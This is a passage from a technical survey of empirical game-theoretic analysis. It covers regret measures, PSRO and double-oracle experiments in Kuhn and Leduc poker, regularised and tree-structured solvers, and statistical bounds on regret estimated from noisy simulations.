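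The distance between two strategies also depends on the measure, and Kroupa and Votroubek compare two. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two mixed strategies assign to the same set of choices. It reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the strategies share no choices, even if one always bids 10.00 and the other always bids 10.01. Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one mixed strategy into the other, so for those two bids it is only 0.01.

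In round 4 of the continuous game, the sum-regret is only 0.07. The first player mixes x = 0 and x = 0.375, while the equilibrium strategy is x = 0.2. The total variation distance between these strategies is 1, the maximum, but the Wasserstein distance is about 0.19, on a range of choices 2 units wide. Kroupa and Votroubek prove convergence in Wasserstein distance for this reason. A sequence of pure strategies that approaches an equilibrium strategy without reaching it converges in Wasserstein distance, but its total variation distance from the equilibrium strategy stays at 1.

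In a game with compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs, strategies with sufficiently low regret are close to some equilibrium in Wasserstein distance. How low the regret has to be depends on the game. In the example of the two firms, if each undercuts with probability 0.9, the regret is 0.001 and the total variation distance from the equilibrium is 0.1 for each firm. If the extra profit from undercutting were 1 instead of 0.01, the same behaviour would have a regret of 0.1. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the regret how far the firms are from equilibrium without knowing how much each gains by undercutting.

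## Experiments in games where the best deviation can be computed

The theorems in the last section cover when low regret is conclusive and how slow double oracle can be in the worst case. To learn how quickly regret falls in ordinary games, and which rule for adding strategies works best, researchers run experiments on games they could solve outright. They run a method such as PSRO as though the game were unknown, giving it only simulated results and the strategies it has trained so far. After each round, a separate program with the full rules computes every player's best deviation over the full strategy set S.

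In their poker experiments, Wang and colleagues estimated each payoff in the table by averaging over 1,000 simulated hands. Their oracle was a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns to predict how much each action will earn. The payoffs were noisy and the responses were only approximately best, but the regret of the resulting profiles was still exact.

### Finding a best response in poker

Most of these experiments use two small forms of poker, Kuhn poker and Leduc poker. In the standard two-player version of Kuhn poker, each player puts in 1 and receives one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. The first player checks or bets 1. After a bet, the second player folds or calls. After a check, the second player either checks, which leads to a showdown, or bets, in which case the first player folds or calls. Leduc poker has six cards, two of each rank, and a second round of betting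 after a shared card is turned over.

The second player in Kuhn poker has six decision points, one for each card after a bet and one for each card after a check. With two actions at each, that makes 64 pure strategies, few enough to try one by one. In Leduc poker each player has hundreds of decision points, and nobody could list the strategies. A program can still find the best one by going through the game tree once:

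1. Fix the other players' strategies.
2. For every point the game can reach, multiply the probability of the deal by the probability that the other players take the actions leading there.
3. Start from the ends of the game and work backwards. At each of the responder's decision points, add up the weighted payoffs of each action over all the hidden cards the opponents might hold, and keep the action with the highest total.

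Suppose the first player always bets with a king, bets with a jack half the time as a bluff, and always checks with a queen. If the second player bets after a check, the first player calls with a queen and folds with a jack. The weights below are the probabilities of the first player's card and action, given the second player's card.

| Second player's card | First player's action | What the first player may hold | Best action | Contribution |
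|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bet | King (0.5) | Fold | −0.5 |
| Jack | Check | Queen (0.5) | Check | −0.5 |
| Queen | Bet | King (0.5), jack (0.25) | Call | −0.5 |
| Queen | Check | Jack (0.25) | Either | 0.25 |
| King | Bet | Jack (0.25) | Call | 0.5 |
| King | Check | Queen (0.5), jack (0.25) | Bet | 1.25 |

The contributions add up to 0.5. The three cards are equally likely, so the best response earns 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.167 per hand. The second player's regret is 0.167 minus what their current strategy earns. With perfect play on both sides, the second player wins 1/18, or about 0.056 per hand, so the first player loses about 0.111 more per hand against the best response than they would with perfect play.

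Step 3 has to make a single decision for all the deals that the responder cannot tell apart. A second player with a queen who faces a bet wants to fold against a king and call against a jack, but has to do the same thing in both cases. A program that picked the best action separately for each deal would let the responder see the opponent's card, and would report 0.333 here, twice the correct figure.

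The computation grows with the size of the game tree, not the number of strategies. Kuhn poker has six deals and five ways the betting can go, so the program evaluates 30 finished hands. Extra players make the tree larger but don't change the method, because the strategies of everyone except the responder are fixed. In a profile from an empirical game, a player who mixes usually draws one complete strategy before the hand begins and keeps to it. An opponent who has just bet is therefore more likely to be using one of the aggressive strategies in the mixture, and the weights in step 2 have to reflect that.

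### Model equilibria and better profiles over the same strategies

Exact regret makes it possible to ask how good the equilibrium of a restricted game is compared with other profiles over the same strategies. Wang and colleagues drew small sets of strategies at random from Kuhn poker, solved each restricted game for an equilibrium, and then searched for the minimum-regret constrained profile (MRCP). These are the sum-regrets in the full game for five draws with five strategies per player:

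| Draw | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium of the restricted game | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Approximate MRCP | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

In the third draw, the restricted game's equilibrium had a sum-regret of 0.78, while another profile over the same ten strategies had 0.30. That difference is large, since no player can lose more than 2 in a hand. Across fifteen draws with five, seven or nine strategies per player, the equilibrium's sum-regret averaged 0.53 and the approximate MRCP's averaged 0.32. The equilibrium had the higher regret in fourteen of those draws and tied in the other. Wang and colleagues also constructed a small game in which the restricted game's equilibrium has the highest true-game regret of any profile in that restricted game.

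Random sets of strategies are a harsh test, however, because a real run adds strategies that respond to earlier ones. Wang and colleagues also ran double oracle and a uniform solver on a random 200-strategy game. They again found lower regret at the MRCP than at the restricted game's equilibrium, but the gap closed as the runs approached an equilibrium of the full game, so the choice of profile matters most when a run stops early.

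The MRCP figures depend on a search that can fail. Jordan, Schvartzman and Wellman, who introduced the MRCP in 2010, searched for it with the amoeba method, which keeps a group of trial profiles and repeatedly replaces the worst one with a point on the far side of the others. That point may have negative probabilities. The 2010 version shortened the step until the point was valid, while Wang and colleagues move the point to the nearest valid profile. In five of the fifteen Kuhn draws, the older version returned a profile with higher regret than the equilibrium. The true MRCP cannot have higher regret than the equilibrium, because the equilibrium is one of the candidate profiles.

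A linear program finds the MRCP exactly in a two-player zero-sum game as small as Kuhn poker, so neither search is needed there. The figures from the improved search may be too high but never too low, so the true gap between the equilibrium and the MRCP is at least as large as the gap in the table.

### Using the same solver to compare methods

The regret at the end of a PSRO run depends on which strategies the method found and which profile the solver picked from them. If two methods use different solvers, a difference in regret could come from either. In the three-strategy game from the last section, double oracle and PSRO with a uniform solver have the same two strategies after the first round, but their sum-regrets are 4 and 3 because their solvers pick different profiles.

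Wang and colleagues therefore separate the solver that directs training from the solver that picks a profile for evaluation. Researchers can train with any solver, but they should use the same evaluation solver for every method they compare.

The effect was large in Leduc poker, where Wang and colleagues compared double oracle with projected replicator dynamics, a solver that Lanctot and colleagues introduced along with PSRO. Replicator dynamics starts from a mixture and repeatedly shifts probability towards strategies that earn more than the mixture does. The projected version also keeps every strategy's probability above a small minimum, so that new responses have to cope with all of them. The verdict depended on how the researchers picked the profiles:

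| Profile from the projected-dynamics run | Profile from the double-oracle run | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Projected dynamics | Nash equilibrium | Projected dynamics is clearly better |
| Nash equilibrium | Nash equilibrium | Little difference |
| Projected dynamics | Projected dynamics | Similar at first, then a small, steady lead for projected dynamics |

The first row shows the comparison as researchers usually made it. It ranks the methods correctly but greatly exaggerates the best method's lead, because most of the gap comes from picking better profiles rather than finding better strategies. Wang and colleagues found the same practice in several earlier papers, including one from their own group, and in OpenSpiel's published code. In some cases they had to reproduce the results to infer that it had been used.

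Even a solver shared across evaluations can be a poor choice. When Wang and colleagues evaluated double oracle in Leduc poker with a uniform mixture, the mixture's regret rose over much of the run, as though new strategies were making the model worse. They conjecture that many of the later strategies exploit the current equilibrium well but otherwise play poker badly. Such strategies belong in the model because they rule out weak profiles, but they shouldn't get equal weight in the solution. Evaluating with a uniform mixture also hid progress in Kuhn poker. After 100 rounds of training against uniform mixtures, the uniform mixture still had high regret, although the equilibrium of the same model had much lower regret.

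They suggest trying all the candidate solvers on all the runs and evaluating with the one whose profiles have the lowest total regret. The solver can also be chosen again at each round, as long as every method gets the same one. Either way, the evaluation gets closer to the MRCP without having to search for it. But when comparing which complete algorithm gives the more stable profile when it stops, each algorithm should use its own solver, since that is what a user would get.

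The distinction also applies to anytime PSRO. In the last section's example, anytime double oracle has a lower sum-regret than double oracle after the first round, but both have the same two strategies then, so all of the improvement comes from the choice of profile. Someone who needs a strategy to play gets the full benefit, but the result isn't evidence that anytime double oracle explores better.

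### Stopping the solver early

If the equilibrium of the model often has high regret in the full game, it may also be a poor opponent to train against. People working on empirical games suspected this before PSRO existed. In 2009, Schvartzman and Wellman found cases where adding best responses to the equilibrium approached a true equilibrium substantially more slowly than adding random strategies. The next year, they and Jordan proposed another rule, which adds the strategy that gains most by deviating from a "rational closure" of the model, roughly a set of strategies that contains the best responses to itself. Lanctot and colleagues later described the problem as overfitting. A response trained against one exact equilibrium may exploit that equilibrium's peculiarities and do badly against everything else.

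Wang and Wellman (2023), in *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, tried the simplest remedy, solving the model less exactly. Their regularised replicator dynamics starts from an equal mixture over X and stops when the sum-regret within the model falls to a threshold λ. If sum-regret does not reach λ within a fixed number of updates, the solver returns the best profile found. The oracle then trains against this rough solution. The threshold applies to empirical regret, so the solver needs no extra information about the full game.

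In two-player Leduc poker, this method reduced exact regret much faster than double oracle, a uniform solver or projected replicator dynamics. It kept its lead over double oracle and projected replicator dynamics when Wang and Wellman evaluated all three with the same solver. A player can lose up to 13 in a hand, and they tried thresholds up to 0.6. A threshold of 0.35 worked best. Higher and lower thresholds did worse, but every threshold they compared with double oracle ended at a lower regret than double oracle did. Stopping after a fixed number of updates worked less well, because the number needed to reach the threshold varied from round to round and was highest in the middle of the run.

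Wang and Wellman also computed the full-game regret of the profiles they trained against. Throughout the run, the rough solutions had much lower regret in the full game than exact equilibria of the same models, even though their regret within the models was higher. The rough solutions were also closer to equilibrium in the full game when Wang and Wellman took the models from a double-oracle run and solved each one both ways. This comparison held the strategies fixed, so the rough solutions did better not only because the method had collected strategies that suited it.

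Training against the MRCP, the profile with the lowest true-game regret, did not work reliably. In Kuhn poker it was slightly faster than double oracle from three of four starting points. In a random matrix game the result depended on the starting point, and in Blotto, a game about dividing forces between battlefields, it could be slower. Wang and Wellman's explanation is that the MRCP may barely change when the model gains a strategy, so the oracle keeps producing similar responses.

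A constructed game in which two players each have 1,000 strategies illustrates this. Both players choosing strategy 1,000 is an equilibrium that gives each of them 100. Payoffs elsewhere are tiny, and the best response to each successive equilibrium is one strategy higher than the last. Suppose X contains strategies 1 and 2.

| Profile to train against | Sum-regret in the full game | Strategy the oracle adds |
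|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium of the model (both choose 2) | 0.20 | 3 |
| Equal mixture of 1 and 2 | 0.15 | 1,000 |
| Approximate MRCP (both choose 1) | 0.02 | 500 |

Double oracle adds strategy 3 and still has 997 strategies left to add. The best response to the MRCP is strategy 2, which is already in X, so the method adds the best strategy outside X, which is strategy 500. This leaves the MRCP unchanged. Responding to the equal mixture adds strategy 1,000 immediately. Replicator dynamics also start from the equal mixture, whose sum-regret within the model is about 0.056, so they return it immediately if the stopping threshold is higher than that.

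The example is hand-made, and a different arrangement of payoffs would favour a different row, but it shows that low regret in a training target is useful only up to a point. The Leduc results are consistent with this, but they come from a few solvers on a few games. A solver that stops early also gives weight to more strategies, so the experiments don't separate the benefit of lower regret from the benefit of training against a more varied opponent.

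With early stopping, a repeated best response no longer proves that the profile is an exact equilibrium. It does prove that the sum-regret in the full game is at most λ, provided that the threshold was reached, the payoffs are exact, and every player's best response over S is already in X. An analyst who wants an exact equilibrium can start with the loose threshold and switch to double oracle later, as Wang and Wellman suggest.

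*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) presents a method that generates several candidate responses and selects among them by "population exploitability", a measure of how well the enlarged strategy set would represent the full game. Neural networks estimate this measure because calculating it for every candidate would take too much computation. Across several two-player zero-sum games, the method reached lower exploitability than earlier versions of PSRO with far fewer rounds of training.

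### Adding mixed strategies to the model

All these methods usually add pure strategies. In the larger versions of rock-paper-scissors from the last section, they may have to add every strategy before they can represent an equilibrium, although adding a single mixed strategy, the equal mixture, would be enough. Finding the best mixed strategy to add is as hard as solving the game, but a rough approximation might help.

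In *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2024) build self-play PSRO on this idea. The algorithm extends anytime PSRO by training one more strategy for each player against the opponent's response while that response is still changing, so the new strategy keeps changing too. Its average over training is a mixed strategy, which the algorithm adds to X at the end of the round along with the usual best response.

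The new strategy learns from games that the algorithm is already playing, so a round of self-play PSRO uses no more simulated experience than a round of PSRO. It does need more computation, and it adds two strategies per player to X instead of one. A plot of exploitability against rounds therefore makes self-play PSRO look slightly better than it is, which a plot against simulated experience avoids.

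McAleer and colleagues compared self-play PSRO with PSRO and anytime PSRO on matrix games, Leduc poker, a small version of Battleship, and Liar's Dice, a bluffing game about hidden dice. In Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, exploitability fell almost steadily for both anytime and self-play PSRO, whereas PSRO's often rises between rounds. Self-play PSRO often converged much faster than the other two, and in many of the games it needed only a few rounds. Speed matters because PSRO may never converge in a large game, so users get whatever the algorithm has produced after a few rounds.

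### Models with a tree structure

In a payoff table, each strategy is a single object, even when the simulator plays out a long sequence of moves. In 2022, Konicki and colleagues proposed keeping some of that sequence by making the empirical game a small tree. In one of their examples, the first player picks one of ten actions, and then a random event, A or B, occurs. The second player sees the event but not the action, and picks one of ten replies.

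In table form, the second player has 100 strategies, one for each pair of replies to A and B, and the table has 1,000 cells. The tree has only 200 endings, plus ten probabilities for the random event. If a simulated game passes through A, its result gives information about all ten of the second player's strategies that make the same reply to A, so the same number of simulations gives better estimates. The tree also adds new strategies without extra training. If the oracle has trained two strategies for the second player, the model can combine the first one's reply to A with the second one's reply to B.

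Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025), in *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO*, report that adding each new response at every decision point would produce 3,000 to 4,000 decision points after only five rounds. So they instead add each response at M decision points per player, favouring points that play is likely to reach and where the response gains most.

The experiments use two games. In the bargaining game, two players have up to five rounds to divide five to seven items. Each player has a private valuation of the items, which totals 10, and a private outside offer to fall back on. Players can choose to reveal whether their outside offer is high or low. The other game has three rounds. In each round, a random event occurs and then each player chooses one of four actions. The payoffs are random.

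In the bargaining game, the tree version reached lower regret than ordinary PSRO with a payoff table, even with M set to 1. M values of 4 and 8 did best. Larger trees cover more of the game, but the simulation budget was fixed, so each path got fewer samples. In the other game, Konicki and colleagues also varied how many of the three rounds' random events the model included. Models with only the first one or two events tended to do better than models with all three.

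A tree also allows solvers that a table cannot support. A Nash equilibrium may rest on an empty threat, such as a player's threat to walk away from any offer below 8 when the outside offer is worth only 3. The player never has to carry out the threat if the other player gives in, so the equilibrium test doesn't exclude it. Subgame-perfect equilibrium does, because it requires the players' strategies to be an equilibrium in every self-contained part of the game. An oracle that trains against empty threats may learn to give in to them. Konicki and colleagues therefore compared the two kinds of equilibrium as training targets and evaluated both sets of runs with both solvers, as the rule above requires.

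With M at 4 or 8, training against subgame-perfect equilibria brought regret close to zero sooner. A permutation test compared the areas under the regret curves from the fifth round on, shuffling the labels of the runs 1,000 times to see how often chance alone gave a larger difference. The p-values were 0.007 for M = 4 with Nash evaluation, and 0.006 and 0.021 for M = 8 with Nash and subgame-perfect evaluation. The results for other values of M were weaker and less consistent. Five values of M and two evaluation solvers make ten comparisons, and none of these p-values is below the 0.005 that a strict correction would require. The advantage is plausible but needs confirming on other games.

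The two games also differ in how far one can trust their regrets. The game with random payoffs has 24 sequences of events and 4,096 sequences of actions, or 98,304 possible endings, which a program can go through in seconds. In the bargaining game, two items of each of three types can be divided in 27 ways, and a player can make each offer with or without revealing the signal. Ten offers can then go in more than 10¹⁷ ways, too many for any program to go through directly. If the evaluation used trained responses there, as the size of the game suggests, the reported regrets are lower bounds, and "near zero" means only that those responses gained little.

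### From small games to large ones

Analysts use empirical games for markets and security problems where no one can compute exact regret, and they choose their methods partly based on results from Kuhn and Leduc poker. This is reasonable only if the methods rank in the same order in large games. Some evidence suggests that the order holds across small games. Wang and Wellman also tested their solver on matrix versions of Hex, Connect Four, misère tic-tac-toe and Go on a four-by-four board, and it converged faster than double oracle and the uniform solver in all four. Regularisation also helped in three-player Leduc poker.

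Other rankings changed even among small games, so results from Kuhn poker alone would have been misleading. Projected replicator dynamics outperformed double oracle in Leduc poker but had almost no lead in Kuhn poker. Training against the MRCP helped from most starting points in Kuhn poker but could hurt in Blotto.

The best training target may also depend on the size of the game. Each response in the Leduc experiments came from 10,000 training episodes, in a game with hundreds of decision points per player. That may be enough to learn a good response, in which case the results depend mostly on the choice of training target. In a game with billions of decision points, the same training would reach almost none of them, and a target that is easy to learn against might do better than one that is theoretically superior. The experiments here can't settle this, because testing it requires games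 too large for exact regret to be computed.

When a game is too large for the best deviation to be computed, one option is to restrict the game to fewer strategies. Wang and Wellman did this with a computer-security game in which an attacker moves through a network of 100 nodes and a defender can protect any subset of them, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ possible defences at each step. They trained 125 varied strategies, treated those as the whole game and ran the solvers on it. Regularised dynamics again converged faster and more consistently than the alternatives, though the regrets are exact only for the 125-strategy game.

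Some of the methods also depend on settings chosen using exact regret, which an analyst wouldn't have in a large game. Wang and Wellman chose a threshold of 0.35 for Leduc poker because it gave the lowest exact regret, and they used 0.6 for the three-player version, 0.5 for the board games and 0.3 for a bargaining game. Wang and colleagues' procedure for choosing an evaluation solver also needs the exact regret of every candidate. In a large game, an analyst would have to take these settings from a smaller game, where payoffs may be on a different scale, or choose them using estimated regrets.

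A more direct test would enlarge one game in steps, for instance by adding ranks to the Leduc deck, and compare the methods at each size until the game tree is too large to traverse. If the order of the methods held and the gaps between them stayed the same or widened, that would be a reason to expect the same in larger games. If the gaps shrank with each step, a method's clear advantage in Leduc poker would be a poor reason to choose it for a market simulation.

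## Estimating gains from noisy simulations when the alternatives can be listed

No program can go through every branch of a realistic market simulation, so an analyst who wants to know what a trader would gain by switching strategy has to run the simulator many times and average the profits. Those averages are noisy. Runs can also take a lot of computing. In a supply-chain game that Wellman and colleagues describe, a single run took seven hours of processor time.

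Suppose the players can choose only from a finite list X, and the simulator can play every strategy on it. Noise is then the only difficulty. With enough runs, the analyst could measure the restricted-game regret of any profile to any precision, and if X includes all of S, that is also the true-game regret. With limited runs, the estimate depends on which profiles the analyst simulates and how they calculate regret from the averages.

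### Which profiles to simulate

Checking a pure profile requires simulating few profiles, but checking a mixed one can require many. Suppose three bidders can each use 100 shading factors, and each mixes two of them. A deviating bidder then faces four combinations of opposing factors, so testing each bidder's 98 unused factors takes 3 × 98 × 4 = 1,176 profiles, plus 8 for the mixture itself. If each bidder mixes five factors, the total is 7,250. If 20 interchangeable players all mix the same five strategies, the other 19 can be divided among those strategies in 8,855 ways, and the analyst would have to test every deviation against each one.

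The analyst can avoid this growth by drawing the opponents' strategies at random from their mixtures before each run. The deviator's average payoff over such runs estimates the expected payoff directly, so the analyst needs only one estimate for each strategy on the list. This adds noise, because payoffs now also vary with the strategies drawn.

An analyst who has no profile in mind also has to find one worth checking. Jordan, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2008), in *Searching for Approximate Equilibria in Empirical Games*, proposed minimum-regret-first search for this. For every pure profile simulated so far, the program records the largest gain among the deviations it has also simulated. It then picks the profile with the lowest recorded gain and simulates one of its untested deviations. The three-bidder auction with factors 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 shows how this works. One possible search starts with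 everyone at 0.7:

| Profile simulated | Switch that leads to it from the profile above | Gain to the bidder who switches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | | |
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.5 | 7.9 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.3 | 8.1 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.7 to 0.3 | 17.7 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.5 to 0.3 | 7.3 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 | −22.6 |

After the fifth simulation, the profile with everyone at 0.3 is the only one with a recorded regret of zero. The only deviation left to test is a switch to 0.7, which loses 22.6. This confirms the equilibrium after simulating six of the ten distinct profiles. A less lucky choice of deviations would have taken longer.

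Until the program has tested every listed deviation from a profile, the recorded regret is a lower bound. The first profile had a recorded regret of zero when the search began because there was nothing to compare it with. Wellman and colleagues report that the search usually finds and confirms a low-regret profile after simulating a small fraction of the possible profiles.

They also describe a version for mixed profiles, which works like double oracle within the list. Each time the program adds a deviation, it must simulate the missing profiles before solving the game again.

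If a rough answer is enough, a two-player game needs very few simulations. Wellman and colleagues give a method from John Fearnley and others for payoffs between 0 and 1. It starts with any strategy a for the first player, finds the second player's best response b, and then finds the first player's best response c to b. The second player always plays b, and the first plays a and c with equal probability. The first player is best responding when they play c, and the second is best responding when the first plays a. Each therefore best responds half the time and loses at most 1 otherwise, so neither can gain more than 0.5 by switching strategies. With 100 strategies each, this requires simulating 199 of the 10,000 profiles. However, a regret of 0.5 is half the payoff range, and finding an exact equilibrium can require simulating every profile.

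All these methods treat a simulated payoff as exact. When the payoff is an average of noisy runs, the largest recorded gain may be due to chance.

### Why the largest estimate is too high

Suppose an analyst tests 20 deviations that all have a true gain of zero, and estimates each gain independently with a standard error of 0.1. Each estimate is correct on average, but regret is the largest gain, and the largest of 20 normally distributed errors averages about 1.87 standard errors. The estimated regret would therefore average about 0.19, although the true regret is zero.

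With 100 such deviations, the largest estimated gain would average about 0.25, so a longer list makes the profile look further from equilibrium even when no deviation on it is an improvement. Four times as many runs would halve both the standard error and the bias.

The bias nearly disappears when one deviation is far better than the others. If one of the 20 had a true gain of 1, noise would almost never push another estimate above it, and the largest estimate would average about 1. The bias is worst near a mixed equilibrium, where every strategy in the mixture earns the same expected payoff.

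Estimated regret is also biased downward if the solver chose the profile using the same data, since an equilibrium of the empirical game has zero empirical regret however noisy the payoffs are.

Fresh samples remove both selection effects. The analyst first fixes the profile, uses one set of runs to select the most promising deviation, and then estimates its gain from new runs of both the profile and the deviation. The new estimate is not biased upward, because its errors did not influence the selection. In the example with 20 deviations, it would average zero.

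The new estimate covers only the selected deviation, which may not be the best one. Suppose two deviations have true gains of 0.05 and 0, and the first set of runs again has standard errors of 0.1. The analyst selects the better deviation only about 64% of the time. The fresh estimate averages about 0.03, below the true regret of 0.05, while the larger of the original estimates averages about 0.085. Reporting both is useful because the true regret lies between their averages.

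### A loss that sampling does not bias

The bias is much larger when a program takes the maximum after every run instead of averaging first. Suppose both players in matching pennies toss fair coins, which is an equilibrium. In any single run, one of a player's two choices would have won a point. If the program uses that choice's payoff every time, the average best payoff is 1 and the average actual payoff is 0, so it estimates a gain of 1 for each player when the true gain is zero. More runs would not help, because the program makes the same mistake in every run.

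In *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization*, Gemp, Marris and Piliouras (2023) found that five earlier measures of distance from equilibrium, including the largest gain and NashConv, are hard to estimate without bias. In the game of Chicken, where each of two drivers wants the other to swerve first, NashConv estimated from sampled play did not have a minimum at the mixed equilibrium.

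They propose a different loss. For each player, it takes the expected payoff of every strategy against the opponents' mixtures, subtracts the average of these payoffs from each one, and sums the squared differences. The total over all players is zero when each player's strategies all earn that player the same payoff, so no player can gain by switching.

The loss involves squares of expected values, and squaring a noisy sample would add its variance to the result. Multiplying two independent samples avoids this, because their expected product is the product of their expectations. In matching pennies with fair coins, one run gives a player's two choices payoffs of 1 and −1, in either order. Squaring and adding them gives 2 every time. Multiplying each choice's payoffs from two independent runs and adding the products gives 2 half the time and −2 the other half, which averages to the correct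 value of zero.

The loss L also bounds regret. With n players, the largest gain is at most √(2nL). But L can be well above zero at a pure equilibrium, since the strategies a player avoids usually earn less than the one they use. To address this, Gemp and colleagues give players a small bonus for randomising, which adds a term to the bound. For two players with ten strategies each, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a bonus weight of 0.01, that term is about 0.05.

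The loss is less useful for reporting a regret than its lack of bias suggests. With two players, an L of 0.0025 allows a regret of 0.1, so a tiny sampling error in the loss changes the bound a lot. Taking the square root of an unbiased estimate also introduces bias. The loss is more useful for finding equilibria, because standard optimisation methods can reduce it using samples that take little computation. In Gemp and colleagues' experiments, gradient descent on the loss outperformed established methods in some games, but in Blotto it slowed down at points that were not equilibria.

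### A guarantee for every payoff

Another approach is to estimate every payoff in the table accurately enough to bound the error in the maximum gain. Suppose each estimated payoff is within η of the exact one. The payoff of a mixed profile is an average of table entries, so its error is also at most η. A deviation gain is the difference between two payoffs, so its error is at most 2η. This bound holds for every deviation on the list, and therefore for the largest gain, so empirical regret and restricted-game regret differ by at most 2η for every profile.

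Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald (2020) use this guarantee in *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* to search for all the equilibria of a game at once. Every equilibrium of the restricted game has an empirical regret of at most 2η, so an analyst who keeps every profile within that bound misses no equilibrium, and every profile kept has a restricted-game regret of at most 4η. An exact equilibrium of the empirical game has a restricted-game regret of at most 2η, even though the solver used the same data to choose it, because the guarantee covers all profiles together.

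Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs required. If a payoff always lies in a range of width c, the average of m independent runs misses its expected value by more than η with probability at most 2exp(−2mη²/c²). Let |Γ| be the number of payoff entries in the table. The probability that any entry misses is at most |Γ| times as large. Setting that equal to the permitted failure probability δ and solving for m gives

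m ≥ c² ln(2|Γ|/δ) / (2η²)

runs for each profile.

If one player in a two-player game has 5 strategies and the other has 10, there are 50 profiles and 100 payoff entries. With payoffs between 0 and 1, and η and δ both set to 0.05, the formula gives about 1,660 runs per profile, or 83,000 in total. Every regret estimate is then within 0.1 of the true value, with 95% confidence. Reducing that margin to 0.01 would take a hundred times as many runs. Increasing the number of payoff entries from 100 to 10,000 would raise the runs per profile only to about 2,580, although there would be far more profiles to simulate.

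The bound is usually pessimistic because it allows for the worst possible distribution of payoffs, and for the payoffs of the profile and the best deviation having maximum errors in opposite directions. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues generated many games with known payoffs, added noise and solved the estimated versions. The regrets of the solutions were consistently below the bound.

### Using the variance of the payoffs

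Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the payoffs, which can be much wider than their usual spread. Bennett's inequality also uses the variance. If v is the largest variance of any payoff in the table, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2 ln(2|Γ|/δ) × (c/(3η) + v/η²)

runs per profile. In the game with 100 entries, suppose no payoff has a standard deviation above 0.1. Then v is 0.01, and the requirement drops from about 1,660 runs to 177. If v is 0.25, the highest possible for payoffs between 0 and 1, it rises to about 1,770, slightly more than under Hoeffding's inequality.

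Analysts rarely know the variance in advance, so Areyan Viqueira and colleagues estimate it from the same runs and add an allowance for the error in that estimate. The formula still includes the range c to cover rare events that the runs may miss. If a trading strategy loses everything once in a thousand days, 100 simulated days will probably contain no such loss, and the measured variance will be too low.

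The analyst can also reduce the variance. In the supply-chain game, much of the noise came from consumer demand, so a strategy looked better than it was if demand happened to be high in its runs. Researchers used the simulated data to estimate how profit depended on demand, then adjusted each strategy's average profit for the demand in its runs. If average demand in those runs was 10 units above its known mean and each extra unit raised profit by 2, they would subtract 20. This method, called control variates, reduced the number of runs needed by up to half.

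### Progressive sampling

All these formulas give every profile the same number of runs, although many profiles are far from any equilibrium. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues sample progressively instead. After a first round of runs, their program calculates how large the errors could be, discards payoffs that are no longer needed, doubles the number of runs for the rest, and repeats. An error bound could fail in any round, so the permitted failure probability has to cover all the rounds together.

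A program looking for pure equilibria can stop sampling a player's payoff at a profile where that player clearly gains by switching. For mixed equilibria, a strategy that does badly against one opposing strategy may do well against another, so the program drops a strategy only if another beats it by a sufficient margin against everything the opponents might still play.

In random zero-sum games with 30 strategies per player, running each profile a fixed number of times took 28.4 million payoff samples to guarantee an error of at most 0.125, on payoffs scaled to between −10 and 10. Progressive sampling used 16.9 million and reached 0.08. With only five strategies per player, it used 940,000 samples compared with 540,000 for the fixed design, because there was little to discard and the early rounds used more samples than they saved. Progressive sampling also saved nothing in Grab the Dollar,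 where two players choose when to reach for a prize. Many profiles in that game give the same payoffs, which leaves few strategies clearly worse than others.

Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald (2022), in *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*, found an error in the guarantee for pure equilibria. In their counterexample, one player has two strategies with true values of 2 and 1, and the opponent has only one strategy. The target error η is 0.2. After the first round, the second strategy looks so much worse that the program stops sampling it, leaving its estimate at 1.45. Later runs bring the estimate for the first strategy to 1.8, which is within the target error. The second strategy then has an estimated regret of 0.35, low enough to pass the test of 2η = 0.4, but its actual regret is 1, above the promised maximum of 0.8.

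An exact pure equilibrium of the finished table still has a regret of at most 2η under the old rule. The problem affects approximate equilibria, which may be all the analyst can find. Mishra and colleagues correct it by requiring a larger estimated regret before the program discards a payoff. They also give a rule for mixed equilibria, with a slightly weaker guarantee. A mixed profile with an empirical regret of γ has a restricted-game regret of at most 2η + 1.5γ, compared with 2η + γ when every payoff is accurate to within η.

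They compared these rules with the method in *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022), which stops sampling a payoff once the estimate is accurate enough, judged by that payoff's own variance and number of runs. In random zero-sum games with 40 strategies per player, also discarding high-regret payoffs saved more than half the runs for pure equilibria and more than 40% for mixed ones when the target error was small. The saving depended on giving each payoff its own error bound. Versions that applied the worst bound to every payoff needed more runs than the 2022 method.

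### Bootstrapped regret

These guarantees can be too loose to be useful when there are few runs. For example, Wellman and colleagues ran each profile of their two-bidder auction only 20 times. Payoffs span 28, and the largest variance is 13.7, so Bennett's inequality puts every payoff error below about 5.63 with 95% confidence. Regret could therefore be wrong by more than 11, so the analyst learns almost nothing from it when payoffs span only 28.

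In 2014, Wiedenbeck, Cassell and Wellman, in *Bootstrap Statistics for Empirical Games*, proposed estimating the uncertainty from the data themselves. The bootstrap treats the observed payoffs as though they were the full distribution and imitates the original sampling:

1. Solve the empirical game and keep the solution fixed.
2. For each profile, draw 20 payoffs at random from the 20 observed, allowing repeats, and average them.
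3. Calculate the regret of the fixed solution in the resulting table.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and look at the distribution of regrets.

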